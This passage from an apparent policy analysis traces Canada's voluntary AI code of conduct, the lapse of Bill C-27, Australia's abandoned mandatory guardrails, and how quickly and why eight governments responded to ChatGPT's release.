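Hemmadi named eight companies in the first group: Ada, AlayaCare, BlackBerry, Cohere, Coveo, OpenText, Ranovus and Telus. By June 2026 the department's official list had grown by about one name a month to 46, including all eight. AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* gives a total of 51 for March 2025, but the official list is the better source.

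Cohere is the only signatory whose main business is training large general-purpose language models, although some others, such as IBM, also make their own. Many signatories mostly use AI or supply parts of it. They include Mastercard, the chipmaker Intel, a charity for blind people and Quebec's regulator of estate agents. The three national AI institutes and the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for technology companies, have also signed.

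OpenAI did not sign the code, although the code's introduction gives ChatGPT as its first example of generative AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic did not sign either. All six had made similar promises at the White House in July 2023. Champagne's spokesperson had said the code was intended for Canadian AI companies, which may explain some of the absences. But American companies such as IBM and Salesforce signed, and Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft had taken part in the consultation.

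### Needless restraint or empty promises

Canada's largest technology company, Shopify, also refused to sign. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, tweeted on the morning of the launch that the code was a product of delusional fear about existential risk. This was a poor description of the code, which is mostly about bias, labelling, testing and security. Many of its measures are ordinary precautions for a company whose AI features other businesses rely on.

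The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* made a more careful case, accepting the need for rules but asking that the code remain voluntary and end once AIDA became law. It complained that the draft did not define generative AI. It also argued, as France did in the AI Act negotiations that autumn, that the developer of a foundation model cannot fully evaluate risks without knowing how customers will use it. The argument is stronger for some measures than for others. A developer may struggle to predict bias in a hospital's use of its model, but it can test for security flaws and publish known limits without knowing who its customers are.

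Some small companies feared that investors would treat the code as a standard and avoid firms that could not meet it. A voluntary code can have this effect, but the number of signatories grew slowly, which suggests that few investors insisted on it.

Civil society groups thought the code was too weak. Two days before the launch, 45 organisations and academics published an open letter comparing it to "a statement of principles" and complaining that it ignored privacy and questionable data practices. The final text covers data quality and bias but mostly leaves privacy to existing law, which the federal privacy commissioner was already using to investigate ChatGPT. During the consultation, some participants had warned that adding rules on matters the law already covered would cause confusion. The concern was reasonable, but the government considered the privacy law out of date and planned to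 replace it through Bill C-27.

The critics also objected to the closed meetings and the lack of enforcement. In the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), ministers called the code "a critical bridge" until AIDA came into force. ISED similarly says on its consultation page that the code would help companies prepare their products before formal regulation. This argument assumed that parliament would pass the bill. It makes sense if a law follows, because companies can try out new procedures while mistakes have smaller consequences, and officials can learn which measures work.

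### The amendments and the end of the bill

The House of Commons industry committee began its review of Bill C-27 on 26 September, the day before Champagne launched the code. Champagne told members he would amend the bill but did not bring the text of his amendments. Two days later the committee passed a motion requiring details, and he described his proposals in a letter on 4 October, according to Michael Walsh, a lawyer at Gowling WLG.

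The full text came on 28 November. In the accompanying letter, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) grouped the changes into five areas: high-impact systems, alignment with other countries, duties along the supply chain, general-purpose systems, and the powers of a new AI and data commissioner. The government now named classes of high-impact use, including hiring decisions and the ranking of social media posts. Developers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT would have to assess and reduce risks before launch, according to The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms*. This would have closed the largest gap that ChatGPT had exposed, because a developer's duty would no longer depend on knowing how each customer would use the system.

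But the amendments were so extensive that the committee was in effect studying a new bill. Many witnesses had already testified, and in December civil society groups asked the committee to hear evidence on the revised text. In their letter, published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2023), the groups said that earlier witnesses had been forced to split their limited time between the bill's different parts.

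The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) also criticized the revised bill, calling it "piecemeal" and warning of unintended consequences. In September 2023, it had recommended that parliament separate AIDA from the privacy reforms to allow proper consultation. Fasken's *Federal government releases amendments to Canada’s proposed AI law* (2023) notes that Champagne presented the bill as essential and urgent. Both sets of critics wanted more time to study the bill, which made a quick vote less likely.

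The committee had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025 and parliament was suspended. Under Canadian rules, the suspension ended every government bill that had not passed. Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* records that C-27 was one of them. The code remained in place without the law it was supposed to lead to. It had no end date, and the Chamber had wanted it to end when AIDA became law, which could no longer happen.

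Signatories that had prepared for AIDA still had better procedures, but they had borne a cost that their competitors were never forced to bear, and companies that had waited lost nothing.

### Canada's policy since 2025

The next government, under Mark Carney, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, in May 2025 and did not revive AIDA. Its main new policy was a strategy, published on 4 June 2026, with C$2.3 billion in spending and few details on regulation (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). The largest sums Riehl lists are C$700 million to help businesses pay for computing, C$500 million for a fund to invest in technology companies, and C$500 million for regional AI projects.

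ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is built around trust. It cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and says that only 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services. Ministers want 60 per cent to do so by 2034. Champagne had also linked trust to adoption in 2023, when he said the code would increase both. The survey shows how little a list of signatories could do for public confidence, though it does not prove that the code failed, since few Canadians can have heard of it. The government now plans a certification programme to help people recognise trustworthy products.

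The Canadian government will also spend C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the previous government launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute is meant to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. Like its British counterpart, it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The government is also putting C$150 million into the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

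Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June 2026, would create new binding rules, though narrower ones than AIDA. The bill is best known for a temporary ban on social media accounts for children under 16. It would also prohibit chatbots from posing as humans and require AI chatbot services to intervene in crises, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). One of the code's 18 measures, identifying AI that people might mistake for a human, would therefore become law.

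The government's reasoning has changed as well. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. The statement is not specifically about the 2023 code, but ministers could hardly now argue that voluntary promises are enough for chatbots.

Bill C-36, introduced five days later, is the third attempt in six years to replace Canada's private-sector privacy law. The law firm Miller Thomson notes that, unlike C-27, the bill has no general framework for AI, though it covers automated decisions. No bill now before parliament includes the code's measures on red-teaming, outside audits or benchmarks for general-purpose models.

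The two bills would create a single regulator for online safety and privacy. It could issue binding orders and fine companies up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator* (2026), an article on the news site BetaKit. Solomon has spoken of "billions of dollars in fines", but at 3 per cent only a company with revenue above C$33 billion could be fined C$1 billion. The largest American technology companies have revenue well above that level, while Cohere's is far below it. In July both bills were still awaiting second-reading debate in the House of Commons, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) and *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).

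Canada still uses voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the government published a framework that asks companies to build data centres responsibly, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed this one. Data centres need land, electricity and public consent, so the companies had more to gain from good relations with Canadian officials than in 2023.

### Australia asks the experts

Australia began with less in place than Canada. Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, asked the National Science and Technology Council for advice in February 2023 and revealed the request a month later at the National Press Club. According to Brookes, Husic warned that if businesses did not manage AI well, the public would expect the government to step in, as it had after recent data breaches at the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank.

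Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who led the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University, headed the work. *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) assessed the opportunities and risks that large language models and similar systems would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and described what other advanced economies had done about them since ChatGPT's release. The experts delivered it on 24 March, less than two months after Husic's request and four months after ChatGPT appeared, so they had few foreign responses to study.

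The report's most useful finding was that a few large companies, mostly American, controlled the models and the resources needed to build them. The experts considered dependence on these companies a risk for Australia. They judged the country fairly strong in robotics and computer vision but weak in the core skills behind language models. They also described risks from inaccurate or biased output and from wider effects on work and public debate.

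On 1 June the government published the report with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. Officials asked whether existing laws were adequate, whether to ban some uses and whether to apply stricter rules to riskier ones. Anyone could reply, and more than 500 people and organisations did. The process was much more open than Canada's that summer, but it was slower and produced no commitments from companies that year.

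### The guardrails Australia proposed

The Australian government gave an interim response in January 2024. It concluded that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm, and said it would consider mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings while leaving low-risk uses largely alone. A temporary expert group would advise on the details.

On 5 September 2024 Husic published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails. Companies would have to make someone accountable for AI, manage its risks, protect data, test and monitor systems, and allow human control. They would also have to tell people when AI was involved, let those affected challenge decisions, share information with other companies in the supply chain, and keep records. Finally, they would have to assess, and be able to certify, their compliance with the other guardrails.

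The paper treated AI as high-risk if it was put to certain uses, such as deciding who gets a job. It also treated the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk, because nobody could foresee all their uses. Australia's approach therefore covered these models from the start, while Canada had to address them by amendment.

Husic asked for views on three ways to make the guardrails binding: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that changed them together, or writing a separate AI act for the whole economy. On the same day, the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, also with ten guardrails. The first nine matched the mandatory ones, but the tenth was for companies to consult the people affected rather than to assess compliance.

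A company that adopted the standard would already have met most of the proposed law's requirements. Canada's signatories did not have this advantage, because they joined the code before the government had written AIDA's regulations or even its amendments.

### The reversal of December 2025

The Labor government was re-elected in May 2025, but Husic lost his ministry. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until officials had checked where existing laws fell short. Husic argued publicly for an AI act.

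The Australian government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* reports that there will be no separate AI act and that the proposed guardrails will not become mandatory. Existing privacy, consumer, copyright, workplace and online safety laws will apply instead. A new AI Safety Institute will monitor and test AI systems and share information about their risks, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*.

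The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, though they thought that avoiding large legal changes fitted the plan's main goal, which was economic. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the plan's aim of a "more competitive, productive and resilient" economy, and the government also hoped to attract investment in data centres.

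In January 2024 the same government had concluded that existing laws did too little to prevent harm in advance. Parliament had passed some privacy reforms since then, but nothing like general duties to test high-risk systems. The government's new economic priorities explain its change of position more easily than any discovery that the old laws were adequate. There is still a case for relying on existing law, because consumer and discrimination law already apply to companies that use AI, and a new act can duplicate them or become out of date.

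The institute has A$30 million and was still recruiting staff in March 2026. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reported that by then the government had also scrapped its proposal for a permanent advisory body of AI experts. The paper added that the public sector's internal transparency measures, another part of the plan, had been disappointing so far.

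### Whether voluntary measures replaced the law

Both governments pursued legislation alongside their voluntary measures. Champagne published far-reaching amendments to AIDA two months after launching the code, which suggests he did not intend the code as a substitute for legislation. Husic published the voluntary standard and the proposed law together. AIDA ended because of a resignation and a slow committee, and Australia's guardrails ended after an election brought in a new minister with other priorities.

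The voluntary measures may still have made these decisions easier. When AIDA lapsed, the Canadian government could point to a code that was still in force, and it did not introduce new rules for chatbots until 17 months later. Australian officials could offer companies guidance instead of imposing duties on them. Neither government had set a deadline for legislating or withdrawing its voluntary text, so neither faced immediate political consequences for inaction.

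Following Canada's voluntary code was most useful to companies that also sold in Europe. A Canadian developer that had kept its promise to describe its training data had already begun to meet one of the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

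## How fast governments moved, and how much ChatGPT caused

Which governments responded fastest depends on which actions are counted. Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy four months after ChatGPT's release, and Canada and Australia look slow by comparison. But Australia's industry minister had asked for expert advice at least a month before the Italian order. It is harder to judge how much of the governments' response ChatGPT caused, because most of them were already working on AI when it came out.

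### Four ways to count the days

The table shows how many days after 30 November 2022 each step came, up to the end of 2023. It separates first steps of any kind from promises of money, new bodies, and orders or penalties under existing law. A range of 63–90 means the step came in February 2023 but the exact day is unclear. A dash means there is no clear example before 2024.

| Government | First step | Money | New body or head | Order or penalty |
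|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 63–90: minister requests expert report (delivered on day 114) | – | – | – |
| France | 63–90: minister consults ethics committee | 196: €500 million for AI clusters | 293: expert committee | – |
| South Korea | 98: minister meets industry | 135: hyperscale AI plan | By 98: task force inside the privacy regulator | 239: fine for OpenAI |
| Britain | 103: taskforce announced | 105: around £900 million for computing (£100 million for the taskforce on day 145) | 200: taskforce chair named | – |
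| Italy | 120: order to OpenAI | – | – | 120: the same order |
| Canada | 125: federal privacy investigation (voluntary code on day 301) | – | – | – |
| Japan | 145: AI Strategy Team meets | 198: subsidy for GPUs | 145: the same team (AI Strategy Council on day 162) | – |
| G7 | 151: ministers' declaration (code of conduct on day 334) | – | 181: working group meets | – |
| Singapore | By 189: discussion paper on generative AI (second AI strategy on day 369) | 369: S$70 million for language models | 189: AI Verify Foundation, for AI testing tools | – |

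Australia and France tied for the earliest step but were not first on any other measure. Britain was the first to promise money, in its March Budget, 30 days before Korea and about three months before France and Japan. Only Italy and Korea imposed an order or penalty on OpenAI in 2023, and both used existing privacy laws.

The sums governments promised are a poor guide to what they spent. Nearly all of the money Korea promised came from a budget that parliament had already passed. In August 2024 Britain's new government withdrew £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised in 2023, including £800 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Japan named the recipient of its subsidy from the start, but France did not choose the universities for its clusters until May 2024. Canada announced a C$2.4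 billion package in April 2024, 494 days after ChatGPT's release.

Governments could set up a new body quickly if they did not need to recruit. Ko Hak-soo, chair of Korea's privacy commission, told the March meeting that the commission had formed an internal task force, Asia Economy reported. Japan's AI Strategy Team consisted of officials from existing ministries. Britain wanted outside researchers and did not name a chair until June.

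New AI laws took at least two years from ChatGPT's release, and the order of countries changes again. Korea's parliament passed one in December 2024 and Japan's in May 2025. Italy's followed on 17 September 2025 (day 1,022), the first national AI law in an EU member state, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Counting days from the release can also make unrelated work look like a response. Korea announced K-Cloud, its programme for data centres with Korean AI chips, on day 12. China's rules on AI-generated media took effect on day 41, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Officials must have prepared both before they saw ChatGPT.

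On day 20, 83 days before the government announced the taskforce, a British MP read the House of Commons a Christmas poem that ChatGPT had written about Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022). The Commons did not hold a general debate on AI until 29 June, day 211. Matt Warman, the MP who opened it, found it extraordinary that there had been none before, according to House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By then the taskforce already had money and a chair, so the debate cannot have pushed ministers into creating it.

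### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. He called this a policy window. Windows are usually short, so they favour people who already have a proposal and can present it as the answer to the new problem. Some windows open after a crisis, while others open on schedule, such as for an annual budget.

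*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Thomas Birkland, 1998) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. Such an event raises attention and gives groups that want change an opening, but it does not guarantee a new policy.

ChatGPT only partly fits this definition. Its launch was sudden and anyone could try it, which is one reason *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a focusing event, but it was not a disaster. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* argues that the policy window opened before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared, which encouraged attempts to regulate systems that did not yet exist.

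This matters because people usually agree on what the problem is after a disaster such as an oil spill. But after ChatGPT's release, an official could reasonably see the problem as privacy, dependence on American companies, slow productivity growth or human extinction. The theory therefore predicts that attention will rise almost everywhere, but not that governments will choose the same policy. It also predicts that the quickest measures will reuse existing powers and proposals.

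Well-organised groups should gain most from such a window. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) use Kingdon's framework in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* to argue that ChatGPT's launch accelerated the concentration of power in large technology companies. The voluntary codes of 2023 are consistent with this, since the largest developers had helped shape the American commitments that the G7 drew on.

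A busy year of AI policy does not by itself show that a policy window had opened, because at least one government had already written a great deal of AI policy without an event like ChatGPT's release. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analysed 63 strategic AI documents that the US government had collected between 2016 and 2020, and found little attention to focusing events in them.

### Attention, laws and budgets before and after

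The clearest measured change is in how often politicians mentioned AI. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the proceedings of 80 national legislatures rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, an increase of 74 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index. Britain had the most (405), followed by the United States (240) and Australia (227).

Part of this rise would have happened anyway. Mentions grew almost tenfold from 2016 to 2023, which implies average growth of about a third a year up to 2022. The growth rate then roughly doubled in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. The count does not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of later models, the EU's AI Act or Britain's summit, but it does show that growth in 2023 was unusually fast.

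Attention to AI kept growing after 2023, whereas attention to a disaster often fades. The 2025 edition, which changed the method to count each sitting only once, found 1,557 mentions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) found that AI's share of substantive speech in 33 parliaments grew from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026. This study has no figures from before ChatGPT's release, so it can show only that the interest lasted.

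However, the number of new laws mentioning AI fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023 across the 128 countries that Stanford HAI's AI Index tracked. Britain, France and Korea each passed three of the 28, and only two of the 28 were mainly about AI. A law usually takes more than a year to pass, so the fall is weak evidence of what politicians wanted. The index also lists eight new national AI strategies for 2023, none from the countries compared here, but it leaves out Singapore's second strategy.

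Speeches in the British parliament suggest that politicians could become excited about AI without a famous product like ChatGPT, and that the government itself helped raise their interest. For the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar collected 1,025 British speeches that mentioned AI between 2015 and July 2022. More than 250 came in 2018, when a House of Lords committee reported on AI and the government agreed a £1 billion deal with the industry.

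She then collected 501 speeches from debates with AI in the title, held between December 2022 and April 2024. Risk appeared as a new topic around the time of the Bletchley summit. The two sets of speeches came from different searches, so they can't be compared to see whether MPs talked about AI more often. But the timing suggests that the summit, which ministers had organised, did more than the chatbot to make MPs talk about risk.

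Evidence from outside the eight countries is also a reason for caution. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found more emphasis on short-term risks, such as disinformation, from 2022 onwards. Academics wrote 31 of the articles and politicians wrote 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers, rather than politicians, led that debate.

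Rafe and Das (2026) ran a stricter test in *Coupled-NeuralHP*. They modelled ten years of American patent publications and Google searches about AI, up to December 2023, and looked for a break around four milestones of 2022, including ChatGPT. They compared these dates with placebo dates, where no real effect should appear, and found no robust break specific to any milestone. The data don't cover governments and end 13 months after ChatGPT's release. Still, the result shows how hard it is to attribute a rising trend to one event.

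Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on national strategies. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) sorts strategies into three waves. The last wave, from 2021 to 2025, includes documents from before and after ChatGPT's release, so this grouping cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect.

The budget evidence is even weaker. Cumulative totals in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition imply that British public bodies awarded AI contracts worth about $600 million in 2021, $80 million in 2022, $290 million in 2023 and $450 million in 2024. The high figure for 2021 makes it hard to attribute the rise after 2022 to ChatGPT. The totals also count many contracts at their maximum value instead of what was actually spent, and they exclude grants.

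### Changed priorities, faster plans or new labels

Several officials named ChatGPT as a reason for acting. Michelle Donelan called it a "Sputnik moment" when she founded Britain's AI Safety Institute. Australia's National Science and Technology Council asked its experts what other advanced economies had done "since the launch of models like ChatGPT", according to the country's Chief Scientist (2023). But ChatGPT was so well known that any minister with an AI plan had a reason to mention it, so these mentions are weak evidence that it caused governments to act.

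Other officials emphasised continuity. Korea's March meeting was the third in a series, and science minister Lee Jong-ho said there that hyperscale AI was closely related to his government's existing policies on data, computing, research and ethics. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Jean-Noël Barrot told deputies in June that France had not waited for ChatGPT, but added in the same answer that a programme on generative AI was probably a week away. In Japan, the AI Strategic Council cited rapid technological change and the G7 summit without naming ChatGPT. Since politicians can choose whichever reason suits them, changes in policy aims and funding are better evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the reasons they gave.

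Korea's April 2023 plan is the best example of relabelling existing work, because it included very little new money. It did, however, shift the emphasis towards text data and language-model applications.

In Canada and France, ChatGPT mostly sped up or redirected work that had already begun, including Canada's AI bill and the second phase of France's strategy. The same was broadly true of the EU's AI Act. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls the story that the chatbot blindsided European negotiators incomplete, noting that in April 2021 the Commission had already proposed a law based on the risks of each use. ChatGPT later helped extend that law to developers of general-purpose models.

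Priorities changed most in Britain, which began to test AI models, and in Japan, whose advisers now wanted the country to develop its own models. Japan's change was not a complete break with earlier policy, though, because its first funding for AI computing dates from two days after ChatGPT's release, too soon to be a response to it.

Italy's order fits none of the three accounts. The privacy authority acted against ChatGPT, so in that sense ChatGPT caused the order. But the authority was applying an old law, much as it had against the chatbot Replika in February.

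Australia, France, Korea and Britain had all taken their first steps before OpenAI released its more capable model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (day 104), though Britain did so only a day earlier. The open letter asking for a six-month pause in training appeared on day 112. Neither GPT-4 nor the letter can therefore explain those first steps.

Both probably affected what happened next. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter when he argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones complained that years of policymaking would lead only to "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators".

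American policy influenced the voluntary codes more directly than ChatGPT did. Seven companies made commitments at the White House 233 days after ChatGPT's release, 68 days before Canada launched its code, and the G7 copied much of the wording. China also had rules for generative AI in force by 15 August, so other governments could see that both rival powers were acting.

Fixed calendars explain many of the exact dates, such as those of Britain's March Budget, the annual trade fair where Emmanuel Macron promised his €500 million, and Japan's yearly innovation strategy. A deadline can speed up or delay an announcement, but it does not explain why so much of the announcement was about generative AI.

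If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, the public would probably still have met a capable chatbot sometime in 2023, and governments would have come under similar pressure a few months later than they did. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Google and others were building similar systems. On this view, progress in language models was the underlying cause of governments' responses, and ChatGPT mainly determined when politicians noticed. The few months still mattered in Japan, because a later release might have come too late for its G7 presidency.

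### Why governments chose different purposes

Domestic companies explain part of the difference. Naver and Kakao asked Korea's science minister for support at the March meeting, and five weeks later he published a plan to help companies like them. This explanation fits France less well, because Mistral did not exist when the government took its first step. Barrot also had aims that did not depend on a company asking for money. He said in June that France could not leave this technology to powerful private interests on which Europe would depend, and he wanted tools shaped by French language and culture.

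The presence of domestic developers does not explain Canada's and Singapore's responses well. Canada had Cohere, but its main new measure in 2023 was a voluntary code. Singapore had no company like Naver and built its models through a public research programme. Domestic developers seem to affect how a government supports national models more than whether it does.

Italy's regulator could issue its order quickly because it already had the legal powers, but it chose to use them so forcefully. France's privacy authority enforced the same law and only opened an inquiry. Regulators in Japan, Korea and Canada also had powers over personal data and left the service running.

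National attitudes might also have played a part. *Meeting the Coming Wave* places Italy among the countries whose parties discuss AI's effect on work mainly as a threat, and Canada among those whose parties stress opportunity. Italy's strict order and Canada's mild code fit this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the study begins in 2023 and covers parties, while Italy's privacy authority is independent of them.

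Japan's G7 presidency was scheduled long before ChatGPT, so it was an independent cause of Japan's diplomacy. Britain, by contrast, hosted a summit because Rishi Sunak decided to in June 2023. The summit helps explain why testing became urgent, but not why he wanted to hold it. Hosting did not make other governments switch from building models to testing them. Korea co-hosted the next summit in May 2024 and France held one in February 2025, and both continued to support domestic developers.

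Habit may explain more than any of these. In *Between Regulation and Promotion*, Busch compared Britain and Germany and argued that policymakers relied less on weighing goals rationally than on their past experience of regulation and the opportunities their political systems offered. He argued that a sense of enormous time pressure made this more likely. Much of what happened in 2023 fits this argument. Italy enforced privacy law, Korea supported its industry, France expanded its research institutes and Japan wrote guidelines. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* also found lasting regional differences, with European strategies emphasising ethical governance and East Asian ones industrial digitalisation.

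Nobody can say precisely how much each explanation matters, because there are only eight countries and several explanations fit most of them. Britain fits the habit explanation least well. It had long left AI to existing regulators, and its privacy authority had powers much like Italy's, yet the government built a laboratory. That choice depended on a handful of advisers and a prime minister who wanted a summit, and an observer in November 2022 could hardly have predicted it.
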